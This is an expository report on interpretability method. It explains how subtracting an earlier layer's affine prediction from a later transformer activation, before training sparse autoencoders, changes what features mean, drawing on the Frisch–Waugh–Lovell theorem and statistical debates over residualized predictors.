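# What a feature means once the predictable part of its input has been removed

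## Layers, features and the predictable part of an activation

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's output from the intermediate numbers the network computes. Much of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector, called an activation, which is usually a few thousand numbers long.

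Nobody can interpret an activation just by looking at its numbers, so researchers break it into features, which are directions in activation space that each ideally represent something a person can name, such as French text or flattery. They usually do this one layer at a time, although most of what a layer holds was already present in the layer before. Some researchers now predict a layer's activation from an earlier layer's, subtract the prediction, and look for features in what is left. Statisticians call this residualization, or partialling out. Subtracting the prediction changes what a feature represents and can change which layer researchers attribute a concept to.

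### Why neighbouring layers resemble each other

Write $h_l$ for one token's activation on its way into layer $l$. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the standard layer as two additions:

$$\hat h_l = h_l + a_l, \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

Here $a_l$ is the output of self-attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_l$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Both steps take a rescaled copy of the vector as input, but the model adds their outputs to the vector itself to produce the next state. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

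Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The activation entering layer 12 is the activation entering layer 10 with only four vectors added.

Those added vectors also tend to shrink relative to the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows rapidly with depth while the outputs of the two steps grow more slowly. The relative size of a layer's contribution drops sharply around the middle of the network and rises again only in the last few layers. As a result, the activations at neighbouring late layers point in nearly the same direction. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction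 and 0 for perpendicular ones. It reports values above 0.95 between neighbours in some later layers (23 to 28 in one case) and classes such layers as "idle".

That label probably goes too far, because the states before and after a layer can have a very high cosine similarity even when the layer makes a sizeable update. If a layer's contribution is a third as long as the stream and perpendicular to everything already in it, all of the contribution is new, but the cosine is still $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/9}$, or about 0.95.

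Similar states do not imply similar updates either. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared the updates from adjacent layers and found an average cosine of about −0.2, so a layer tends to undo a little of what the previous one added. "Carried forward" is therefore a good but approximate description of the stream.

The simple sum also does not describe some new models. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) proposes a design that widens the residual stream. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), learned matrices mix several parallel streams in this design, and most interpretability techniques do not transfer to it directly because they assume a single stream.

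### Dictionaries, probes and explained variance

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its motivation is the superposition hypothesis: networks seem to represent many more features than an activation has coordinates, by giving them overlapping directions. An SAE therefore learns a dictionary with far more directions than coordinates, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, write it like this for an activation $x$:

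$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets entries below a threshold to zero. The output $f(x)$ is the sparse code, a long list of strengths that are nearly all zero. The second equation, the decoder, adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by its strength, to give the reconstruction $\hat x$. A feature is one column together with its strength on each input (many papers call it a "latent"). For the smallest Qwen3 model in the set, the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 65,000 entries and are trained toward an average of 80 or 160 active entries per token.

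Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{size of } f(x))$$

The reconstruction term penalises the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The sparsity term penalises active entries, by counting them or adding up their strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the sparsity term, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. Some variants drop the sparsity term and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

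This loss measures only how well a dictionary of directions rebuilds the target vectors and how few entries are active, not what the directions mean. A researcher who changes the target should therefore expect a different dictionary.

Researchers name features after finding them. In the most common method that Shu and colleagues describe, researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and summarise what those texts have in common. Similarly, one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was labelled "sycophantic praise" because phrases like "a generous and gracious man" activate it strongly. Such a label predicts when the feature will be active. In *Position*, a paper on what evidence interpretability claims need, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a label can predict activity on new text very well without giving any information about the feature's causal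 role.

To score a reconstruction, researchers use explained variance (EV):

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat x\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar x\|^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean activation over the dataset. Guessing the mean every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The measure has a blind spot that He and colleagues note: it treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they disturb the model's later computation. The same formula can score a prediction of one layer from another, where it usually goes by the name $R^2$.

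To train a probe, the researcher instead picks a property in advance, labels some inputs with it, and fits a simple predictor to recover the label from the activation. In a typical case, *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) trains a separate linear classifier at each of the 268 layers in six multilingual models. Each classifier uses the activation of a sentence's last token to predict which of five languages the sentence is in, and is trained on 5,000 sentences per language. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from that layer, but not that the network uses it. Zhao (2026) makes this point in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writing that a probe can correlate with a concept that the model never uses.

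### Subtracting the prediction

Residualization between layers comes down to one formula:

$$\text{remainder} = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

The square matrix $A$ and the vector $c$ define an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. The first stage fits them by least squares, so that the prediction $A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c$ is as close as possible to the later activation on a sample of tokens. The second stage, for instance training an SAE, uses only the remainder. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) build dictionaries for language models this way, aiming for each one to encode "what is new at its layer".

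The remainder is "new" only in a narrow sense. It differs from the layer's own contribution, $h_{l+1} - h_l$, which is what the formula gives if $A$ simply copies its input and $c$ is zero. A fitted $A$ can remove more. If a layer doubles the strength of one direction, or copies a signal from one direction into another, it has changed the activation, but the change is linear in what was already there, so the regression predicts it and the subtraction removes it.

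Information already present elsewhere in the model can also be counted as new, because $A$ has access only to the same token's earlier activation. If attention brings in a fact that has been present in a neighbouring token's activations for ten layers, and nothing in this token's earlier activation predicted it, the fact stays in the remainder. As Poduval and colleagues acknowledge, so does anything the layer computes from its input that no affine map can reproduce. "New" more accurately means "not predictable by an affine map from this token's activation at that particular earlier layer". The earlier layer need not be adjacent, and in their experiments on the language model Pythia-1.4B it is six layers back.

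The subtraction also means that explained variance can be measured against two totals: the variance left after subtraction or the original variance. Suppose the affine map explains 80% of the later layer's variance and an SAE explains 70% of the remaining 20%. With the exact prediction added back, the full reconstruction explains 80 + 14 = 94% of the original variance. Both 70% and 94% are correct for the same SAE, so readers need to know which total a figure refers to.

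The word "residual" has two meanings here. In "residual stream", it refers to a design in which layers add to their input, and the stream is the whole activation. In regression, a residual is the part of a value that a prediction doesn't account for. The abstract of *ReSAE* uses both senses within a few lines. From here on, "remainder" means the regression residual, and "residual stream" keeps its usual meaning.

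### Three questions behind one claim about a layer

Papers often state that a concept "is represented at" or "emerges in" some layer. This can mean that one can read the concept off the activation there, that the layer holds something about the concept that earlier layers did not already supply, or that the network relies on the concept at that point to produce its output. Probes test for the first of these and remainders for the second.

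To find out whether a network uses the information in an activation, researchers have to intervene in the computation. In activation patching, for example, they run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. Joshi and colleagues insist on distinguishing between information that can be read from an activation and information the network uses. In their example, being able to decode a model's refusal of harmful requests from a layer is not enough to conclude that the layer computes refusal.

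The language of a text makes a good test case, because anyone can tell Portuguese from Thai and the three answers still come apart.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested how readable a text's language is at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a classifier at every layer to distinguish about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences for each. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Judged by readability alone, this model represents a text's language at every layer. However, *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that language information weakens in the middle layers of several model families, and *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) warns that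 different methods of reading a language from the same layer can give conflicting results.

Similar F1 scores across layers don't show whether a later layer computes anything new. A score of 0.88 at layer 8 is consistent with the stream carrying information about the language forward from layer 1, or with layer 8 computing it again. The first seems much more likely. Thai scores 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, probably because it is the only language in the data written in Thai script, so the characters are enough to identify it. If so, an affine map from layer 1 should predict most of the "Thai" in layer 8, and little of it should be left in the remainder. Martins and Dunn did not subtract anything, so their results don't test this.

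In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to test what information the model uses at each layer. They gave Llama 2 7B pairs of translation prompts. One prompt might ask for "book" from German into Italian, and the other for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Up to layer 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for lemon. From layer 12 it produced "limone", the Italian word for lemon, and from about layer 16 it produced "libro", the Italian word for book. The activation at that token therefore starts to determine the output language at layer 12 and the concept a few layers later.

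The comparison is loose because the two models differ, and the language a model is about to write in is a different property from the language it has just read. Dumas and colleagues also mention a study of factual recall in which the order of language and concept was reversed, so layer 12 is not a general location for language. Probes and patching do sometimes agree. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that both pointed to the early layers for gender-associated styles of wording. But a researcher with only the probe scores for a text's language would have had no reason to single out layer 12 or any other layer.

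Suppose someone trains an SAE on the remainder at layer 8, and one of its features is active on Portuguese sentences and almost nowhere else. The usual procedure would label it "Portuguese". That label is based on whole sentences, whose language was readable from the first layer on, but the SAE learned the feature from vectors with whatever an earlier layer could predict already removed. Does the label describe Portuguese, or only some part of it that the prediction missed? And does the feature show that layer 8 is where the model represents Portuguese?

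## What regression theory says about a variable with its predictable part removed

The problem with the "Portuguese" feature also arises in a regression with two correlated variables, where it can be solved exactly. Let $X_1$ be the earlier layer, $X_2$ the later layer, and $y$ the outcome to predict. A least-squares fit predicts $y$ as $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$ plus a constant. If a researcher replaces $X_2$ with its remainder, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem gives the remainder's coefficient.

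Econometricians named the theorem after Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh, who published it in 1933, and Michael Lovell, who returned to it in 1963. Statisticians had known the result since a 1907 paper by Yule, according to *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020).

### The theorem and its proof

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a population version and a sample version. The population version concerns true variances and covariances, with no sampling error. Write $\tilde X_2 = X_2 - (aX_1 + c)$ for the remainder, where $a$ and $c$ give the best linear prediction of $X_2$ from $X_1$. Then

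$$\beta_2 = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\tilde X_2,\, y)}{\operatorname{var}(\tilde X_2)}$$

When a regression predicts $y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, the coefficient of $X_2$ equals the slope from regressing $y$ on only the part of $X_2$ that $X_1$ does not predict.

The sample version holds for an actual table of $n$ observations. In *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), another textbook, $X_1$ and $X_2$ may each be a block of many columns, as an activation would be:

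$$\hat\beta_2 = (\tilde X_2^{\top}\tilde X_2)^{-1}\tilde X_2^{\top}Y, \qquad \tilde X_2 = (I-H)X_2, \qquad H = X_1(X_1^{\top}X_1)^{-1}X_1^{\top}$$

Multiplying a column of data by $H$ gives its best prediction from the columns of $X_1$, one of which is all ones to supply the constant. Multiplying it by $I-H$ gives what is left after subtracting that prediction.

The proof takes a few lines. Fit the joint regression, $Y = X_1\hat\beta_1 + X_2\hat\beta_2 + e$. The error $e$ is perpendicular to every column of $X_1$ and $X_2$, because otherwise some change in the coefficients would make it shorter. Now multiply both sides by $I-H$. The $X_1$ term vanishes, since $X_1$ predicts itself perfectly. $X_2$ becomes its remainder, and $e$ stays as it was, since $X_1$ predicts none of it:

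$$(I-H)Y = \tilde X_2\hat\beta_2 + e$$

Each column of the remainder $\tilde X_2$ is a combination of columns of $X_1$ and $X_2$, so $e$ is perpendicular to the remainder too. That is the defining condition of a least-squares fit, so $\hat\beta_2$ is the coefficient of the residualized $Y$ on $\tilde X_2$. The original $Y$ gives the same coefficient because it differs from the residualized $Y$ only by $HY$, which is a combination of the columns of $X_1$ and so perpendicular to $\tilde X_2$.

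It follows that residualizing $X_2$ is essential and residualizing $Y$ is optional. A researcher who residualizes only $Y$ will generally get a biased estimate.

The proof uses no assumption about how the data arose, so the equality holds even in a dataset whose true relationships are far from linear, as long as both steps use the same observations. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* proves that the usual robust standard errors are also identical in the joint and two-step regressions when the researcher residualizes both sides. The classical ones need a correction, because software running the second step leaves the first step's columns out of its degrees-of-freedom calculation. This correction can matter with activations. If $X_1$ has 2,000 columns, $X_2$ has one, and there are 10,000 tokens, the uncorrected standard error is about 11% too small.

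### A worked example

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and $y = X_1 + X_2$ exactly.

The slope of $y$ on $X_2$ alone is the covariance of $y$ and $X_2$ divided by the variance of $X_2$, or $(0.8 + 1)/1 = 1.8$. This is larger than 1 because cases with a high $X_2$ also tend to have a high $X_1$, which also raises $y$.

The best prediction of $X_2$ from $X_1$ is $0.8X_1$, so the remainder is $\tilde X_2 = X_2 - 0.8X_1$. Its variance is $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$. Its covariance with $X_1$ is zero and its covariance with $X_2$ is 0.36, so its covariance with $y$ is also 0.36. The slope of $y$ on the remainder is therefore $0.36/0.36 = 1$, which is the coefficient of $X_2$ in the original equation.

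To see what happens to $X_1$, substitute $X_2 = \tilde X_2 + 0.8X_1$ into the equation:

$$y = X_1 + X_2 = 1.8X_1 + \tilde X_2$$

Residualizing $X_2$ leaves its own coefficient alone and changes the coefficient of $X_1$ from 1 to 1.8.

| Variables used to predict $y$ | Coefficient of $X_1$ | Coefficient of $X_2$ or its remainder |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1.8 | – |
| $X_2$ alone | – | 1.8 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1 | 1 |
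| Remainder of $X_2$ alone | – | 1 |
| $X_1$ and remainder of $X_2$ | 1.8 | 1 |

*Unraveling Residualization* (Salmerón Gómez, García García and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that the intact variable's new coefficient is $\beta_1 + \beta_2 a$, here $1 + 1 \times 0.8$. The intact variable is credited with everything the two variables share, and its coefficient is the one it would have had if $X_2$ had never entered the regression. The predictions of $y$ and the total explained variance stay the same, but the division of that variance between the two variables changes.

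### What the coefficient and the remainder mean

The coefficient of 1 on the remainder describes how $y$ changes with $X_2$ when $X_1$ is fixed. Among cases with $X_1 = 1$, the predicted part of $X_2$ is always 0.8, so a case that is one unit higher on $X_2$ is also one unit higher on the remainder and on $y$. The coefficient of 1.8 on $X_1$ describes how $y$ changes with $X_1$ when the remainder is fixed. If two cases have the same remainder but differ by one unit in $X_1$, they also differ by 0.8 units in $X_2$, so $y$ differs by $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$.

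"At a fixed $X_1$" describes a comparison between cases that already exist. *Linear Model and Extensions* warns against interpreting it as actually holding $X_1$ constant, which requires an experiment or assumptions about how the data arose, not just linear algebra. If the relationship between the variables is curved, the slope may also differ across values of $X_1$, and the single coefficient then averages over those slopes.

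It is tempting to think of the remainder as $X_2$ with some contamination removed. The numbers do not support this. In the example, the remainder's correlation with $X_2$ is only 0.6, and it can rank cases in the opposite order:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Remainder of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Case B | −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Case A has much more $X_2$ but a smaller remainder. A high remainder means that a case has more $X_2$ than expected from $X_1$, and such a case can still have very little $X_2$.

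Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, discuss an example from the psychologist James Breaugh, who used data on professional basketball players to test whether taller players get more rebounds. They did, but only if he did not control for weight. Height and weight are so strongly correlated that Breaugh doubted whether height with weight removed could be interpreted at all. A player with a high value on this variable is tall for his weight, so a slim guard might well have a higher value than a heavy centre who is a head taller. Breaugh concluded that one cannot infer from such a variable how height would matter if height and weight were unrelated.

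When researchers residualize each variable against the other, as a reviewer suggested to Wurm and Fisicaro, the two remainders are as strongly correlated as the originals but with the opposite sign. In the example above, a correlation of 0.8 between $X_1$ and $X_2$ becomes −0.8 between their remainders, which suggests that the remainders are not cleaned-up versions of the original variables.

### The dispute over residualized predictors

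Wurm and Fisicaro were writing for psycholinguists, who often want to separate the effects of correlated properties of words and sentences. Many had started to residualize one property on another to deal with collinearity, or strong correlation among predictors. Wurm and Fisicaro found examples in at least a dozen papers from 2012 in three leading journals. The stated reasons for residualizing included measuring a predictor's "unique contribution" and ensuring "a true effect".

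They reanalysed a small dataset in which ten people each read seven sentences. The outcome was reading time in seconds. The predictors were a sentence's number of words and its number of new arguments (roughly, the people and things it introduces), which had a correlation of about 0.70. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that also allows for differences between readers and between sentences. An asterisk marks coefficients that were statistically significant:

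| Predictors | Words | New arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Each one alone | 0.437* | 1.512* |
| Both, in their original form | 0.317* | 0.664 |
| Remainder of words, with new arguments intact | 0.317* | 1.512* |
| Words intact, with remainder of new arguments | 0.437* | 0.664 |

This is the pattern the theorem predicts. Residualizing the number of words did not change the result for words, including its standard error. But the coefficient of new arguments more than doubled and became significant, even though that variable itself was unchanged. Wurm and Fisicaro write that, for new arguments, the analysis in the third row "controls for nothing."

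In one published study that Wurm and Fisicaro cite, the researcher found an effect of similarity between speech sounds, then residualized similarity against three related variables to check that the effect was real. The coefficient, standard error and $t$ value were identical before and after. If those variables were already in the model, residualizing could not have changed these values, so the check could not have failed. Simulations by Wurm and Fisicaro suggest that residualizing one predictor can greatly change the results for the one left intact. When two predictors had a correlation of 0.75, residualizing the stronger one raised the chance of detecting the weaker one's effect from 6% to 62%. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance fell from nearly 100% to 70%.

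Ecologists had argued about residuals a decade earlier, but mostly about a different practice, in which researchers regressed an outcome on a nuisance variable and then compared groups on the residuals, without residualizing the group variable. *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) found this procedure in 8% of the papers published in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999 and 2% of those in *Ecology*. Freckleton (2002), in a paper with the same main title, criticised the regression of residuals as a substitute for multiple regression. The theorem supports the critics, because it requires residualizing the group variable, which these ecologists had not done, and makes residualizing the outcome optional.

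Some critics go further and say that residualizing predictors biases coefficients and standard errors. Whether they are right depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. The value 1.8 correctly estimates how $y$ varies with $X_1$ when $X_2$ is free to vary along with it, but it is wrong as an estimate of what $X_1$ contributes alongside $X_2$. Mumford, Poline and Poldrack (2015), in *Orthogonalization of Regressors in fMRI Models*, show how easily researchers can confuse the two. They simulated brain scans in which a stimulus had a true effect of 1 and the feedback that followed it had a true effect of 2. After they residualized feedback on the stimulus, the estimated effect of the stimulus was about 3. They recommend describing such an estimate as "unadjusted for feedback" and consider the procedure rarely warranted in brain imaging.

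The main defence of residualization comes from economists based largely at the University of Granada. In *Residualization*, García, Salmerón and colleagues quote Wurm and Fisicaro's verdict that the method is "not the hoped-for panacea", and reply that critics have missed its main benefit. They accept the algebra, and prove that the model's fit, its predictions and the significance test for the residualized variable stay the same. They argue that the researcher gains a new interpretation, because the coefficient now describes the isolated part of the variable. They also show that the standard errors of the intact variables either stay the same or shrink. Salmerón Gómez and colleagues, from the same group, concede that the theorem yields identical estimates, but still argue that the different interpretation justifies residualization as a method in its own right.

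The worked example contradicts part of this defence. It supports Mumford and colleagues, who write that the intact variable's interpretation changes, over García and colleagues, who write that only the residualized variable's does. The coefficient on $X_2$ compares cases at a fixed $X_1$ whether or not $X_2$ is residualized, and the theorem guarantees that its value stays the same. The coefficient on $X_1$ goes from 1 to 1.8 because it no longer compares cases at a fixed $X_2$. The smaller standard errors also don't reflect any new information about how to separate the two variables. If one adds random noise to $y$ in the example, residualizing $X_2$ cuts the standard error of $X_1$'s coefficient by 40%, but the more precise estimate is of 1.8 rather than 1.

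Residualizing is easier to justify when the researcher has a reason to assign the shared part to one variable. Mumford and colleagues accept it for centring. Subtracting the average age from everyone's age residualizes age on the constant, and it changes the intercept from the predicted brain response of a newborn to the predicted response at the average age. Wurm and Fisicaro speak well of a 2006 study of whether people's ratings of how common a word is add anything to objective counts. The researchers residualized the ratings on the counts and added the remainder to a model that was otherwise complete.

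Layers of a network probably belong in this category too. A network computes the later activation from the earlier one, so crediting the shared part to the earlier layer is a reasonable convention. But the warning about names still applies. Wurm and Fisicaro describe a paper that reported an effect of "residual meaningfulness" and called it "meaningfulness" by the end of the same sentence. Labelling a feature of the remainder "Portuguese" risks the same mistake.

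### Where the theorem stops

The theorem concerns least-squares coefficients for an outcome and a set of variables that the researcher has fixed in advance, so it covers a linear probe fitted by least squares. If the probe predicts a numerical property from the earlier and later activations together, the later activation's coefficients are exactly those of its remainder. The equality is not exact for logistic regression, which is often used when the property is a category such as a language.

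An SAE is even further from the theorem's setting, because it has no outcome $y$ and its features don't exist until training has produced them. Ahrens, Ashwin and colleagues (2021) faced a version of this problem with text in *Bayesian Topic Regression for Causal Inference*. They wanted to estimate the effect of one variable on an outcome while controlling for the topics of a document, such as a customer review. The theorem would let them do this in separate stages if they could first residualize on the topics. But the model had to learn the topics, partly from the outcome, so they fitted everything jointly. On synthetic data with correlated text and numerical variables, this gave less bias than any of the methods they compared it with. Their finding about bias doesn't transfer directly to an SAE, which doesn't learn from an outcome. The obstacle is similar, though, because the theorem requires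 the columns of data to exist before the first stage begins.

The encoder's threshold is another reason the algebra doesn't apply. Least squares gives $X_2$ the same coefficient before and after residualization because the coefficient of $X_1$ can rise to make up exactly for what was subtracted. A feature that switches on above a threshold has no other coefficient that can compensate in this way. For example, a feature that is active whenever its input exceeds 0.5 is active on case A but not case B when applied to $X_2$, and on case B but not case A when applied to the remainder of $X_2$.

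## Why a dictionary trained on the remainder learns different features

An SAE learns whatever features lower its loss, so any effect of residualization on those features must come through the loss. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect exactly for diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove some of it at each of many steps. The same network runs at every step, so each of its layers produces a sequence of activations, each much like the one before. Yeung and colleagues predict each activation from the previous one, subtract the prediction, and train a single SAE on the whole residualized sequence. They call this method ReSAE, the name Poduval and colleagues use for their language-model method, so this report calls the two "timestep ReSAE" and "layer ReSAE", though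 the algebra is the same for both.

### The same information, a different error

For two layers with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, residualization keeps $h_1$ and replaces $h_2$ with the remainder $r = h_2 - (Wh_1 + c)$. The fitted matrix is $W$ from here on, because $A$ will stand for a concept. Adding the prediction $Wh_1 + c$ back to $r$ recovers $h_2$ exactly, so $h_1$ and $r$ together lose no information. The remainder alone does lose some, since two tokens with very different $h_2$ can have the same $r$.

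Stacking the two activations into one long vector $h$ turns the subtraction into a single matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ r \end{pmatrix} = Lh - \text{constant}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ -W & I \end{pmatrix}$$

Each additional step in the sequence adds another $-W$ just below the diagonal. The determinant of $L$ is always 1, so $L$ has an inverse.

The first activation and the remainders differ in scale, and one of them would otherwise dominate the loss. Yeung and colleagues therefore centre each coordinate and divide it by its standard deviation. With those standard deviations on the diagonal of a matrix $S$, the SAE's input is $x = S^{-1}(Lh - \text{constant})$. Any reconstruction $\hat x$ corresponds to a reconstructed sequence $\hat h$, which one finds by undoing the same steps. Subtracting one from the other cancels the constants:

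$$x - \hat x = S^{-1}L\,(h - \hat h)$$

and taking the squared length of both sides gives their Proposition 1:

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 = (h - \hat h)^{\top} M\,(h - \hat h), \qquad M = L^{\top}S^{-2}L$$

An SAE trained on the residualized sequence still learns to reconstruct the original activations, but with a different measure of error. When $W$ is zero, this measure reduces to the ordinary loss, the sum of squared errors across coordinates.

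The worked example from the regression section shows how the two measures differ. Each "layer" in that example was a single number with variance 1, the fitted slope was 0.8, and the remainder had variance 0.36. If a reconstruction is off by $e_1$ at the first layer and $e_2$ at the second, the ordinary loss is $e_1^2 + e_2^2$, while the loss on the residualized pair is $e_1^2 + (e_2 - 0.8e_1)^2/0.36$.

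| Error at layer 1 | Error at layer 2 | Ordinary loss | Loss after residualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 1.64 | 8.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.78 |

The errors in the first two rows are the same size. The first pair follows the usual relationship between the layers, so the second error adds nothing to the penalty for the first. The penalty for the second pair is eight times as large because that pair contradicts the relationship.

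### The metric as a precision matrix

Multiplying out $M$ in this example gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 \\ -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the two layers. Statisticians call an inverse covariance matrix a precision matrix. An error weighted by it is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a deviation is given how the variables normally vary together.

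This way of building a precision matrix is standard in statistics. *Covariance Estimation* (Pourahmadi, 2011) surveys methods that regress each variable on the ones before it and assemble the matrix from the slopes and the remainders' variances. These methods require the variables to be ordered in advance. *Regularized estimation of large covariance matrices* (2008) limits each regression to the $k$ closest predecessors. Timestep ReSAE corresponds to $k = 1$, with whole activations in place of single variables. In this first-order model, the third activation depends on the first only through the second, so $M$ has no entries that link the first and third.

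Proposition 1 holds for any data, but interpreting $M$ as a precision matrix requires assumptions. Yeung and colleagues assume that the first activation and the remainders are independent Gaussians, and that the coordinates within each are independent. Least squares guarantees only that a remainder is uncorrelated with the activation it was predicted from. In a language model, the remainder at layer 18 after a prediction from layer 12 could still correlate with layer 6. $M$ is therefore the precision matrix of a simplified model of the activations, and it is the precision matrix of the activations themselves only in toy cases like the one above.

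The derivation also applies to layer ReSAE, whose total loss is a sum over layers. The only difference is that Poduval and colleagues divide each layer's remainder by a single number instead of rescaling each coordinate separately.

### Which concepts the dictionary keeps

An SAE can use only a few entries at a time, so it can't rebuild its input perfectly, and the loss determines what it leaves out. If it could rebuild the input perfectly, both losses would be zero and the choice between them would hardly matter.

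Suppose a concept enters at layer 1 in direction $v$, and the fitted map carries it to $Wv$ at layer 2. A feature that spans both layers needs the weights $(v, Wv)$ to represent this concept in the original activations. After residualization it needs only $(v, 0)$, because the prediction already supplies the second part. A concept that first enters at layer 2 is represented by $(0, u)$ in both cases. Timestep ReSAE uses six denoising steps, so a concept that enters at the second step and persists occupies five blocks in the raw sequence but only one after residualization.

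Suppose the SAE has room for only one of two equally common and equally strong concepts, with the slope and scales of the example. Omitting the carried-forward concept produces the errors in the first row of the table, and omitting the new concept produces those in the third. Under the ordinary loss, omitting the carried-forward concept causes the larger error (1.64 against 1.00), so the SAE keeps that concept. After residualization, omitting the new concept causes the larger error (2.78 against 1.00), so the SAE keeps the new one instead. Subtraction alone would make both errors 1.00. The new concept's error is larger because residualization also divides by the remainder's small variance.

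Yeung and colleagues derive two predictions from the metric. An SAE trained on the residualized sequence should reconstruct the remainders better and the raw activations worse than an ordinary SAE, and its features should concentrate at single steps. Both predictions held in their experiments.

In layer ReSAE, each layer has its own SAE and its own budget of active entries, so no single feature spans several layers. The duplication occurs across dictionaries, where an ordinary SAE at layer 12 may need its own entry for a concept that the layer-6 dictionary already contains. Separate SAEs also introduce a difference that a change of metric doesn't account for. An ordinary SAE at layer 12 depends only on the layer-12 activation, whereas the remainder depends on the activations at both layers 6 and 12. Two tokens with identical layer-12 activations can therefore activate different remainder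 features if their layer-6 activations differ.

### What a feature for concept B responds to

Most real concepts probably fall between the two cases discussed so far, carried forward and new, because the earlier layer predicts them imperfectly. For these concepts, the meaning of a feature changes.

Let A be "the sentence contains a harsh word such as *terrible*", which an early layer can represent, and B be "the sentence is a complaint", which only a later layer works out. Suppose 60% of sentences with a harsh word are complaints and 10% of the others are. The best affine prediction of B is then $0.1 + 0.5A$, with each concept coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent. If A holds for 200 tokens in every 1,000, the four combinations look like this:

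| | Tokens | Predicted B | Actual B | Remainder | Share of the remainder's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 120 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 16% |
| B without A | 80 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 54% |
| A without B | 80 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 24% |
| Neither | 720 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 6% |

A feature that follows the remainder activates more than twice as strongly on a polite complaint as on a harsh one. If its threshold were 0.5, it would miss 120 of the 200 complaint tokens. The texts that activate it most strongly would all be polite complaints, so if a researcher labelled the feature "complaints", the label would fit all of those texts but misdescribe the feature.

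An overall comparison wouldn't reveal the problem either. A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and *The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006) shows that a variable then correlates at 0.866 with its own remainder. By that measure, the feature tracks complaints well. When the two variables correlate at only 0.10, the correlation with the remainder rises to 0.995, so the ordinary label does little harm for a concept that earlier layers barely predict. If the earlier layer predicts B completely, no remainder is left for a feature to represent.

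Feature strengths in these SAEs can't fall below zero, so the negative values, which correspond to "A without B", need a second feature that points the opposite way. (The decoder's constant offset can absorb the −0.1 on ordinary tokens.) This second feature marks the absence of an expected complaint, as in "a terrible storm hit the coast". Absences are hard to see in a list of texts. Every text on the list would contain a harsh word, so a researcher could easily label the feature "harsh words" and conclude that the later layer represents them, even though the subtraction has removed everything about harsh words that the earlier layer could predict.

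This arithmetic describes an idealised case with two yes-or-no concepts and one direction for B. In a real model, "A" stands for everything that helps predict B in an earlier activation of several thousand numbers. Neither ReSAE paper compares a feature's activity on expected and unexpected instances of the same concept, so I am inferring the shift from how the method works, but I expect it wherever the prediction partly succeeds.

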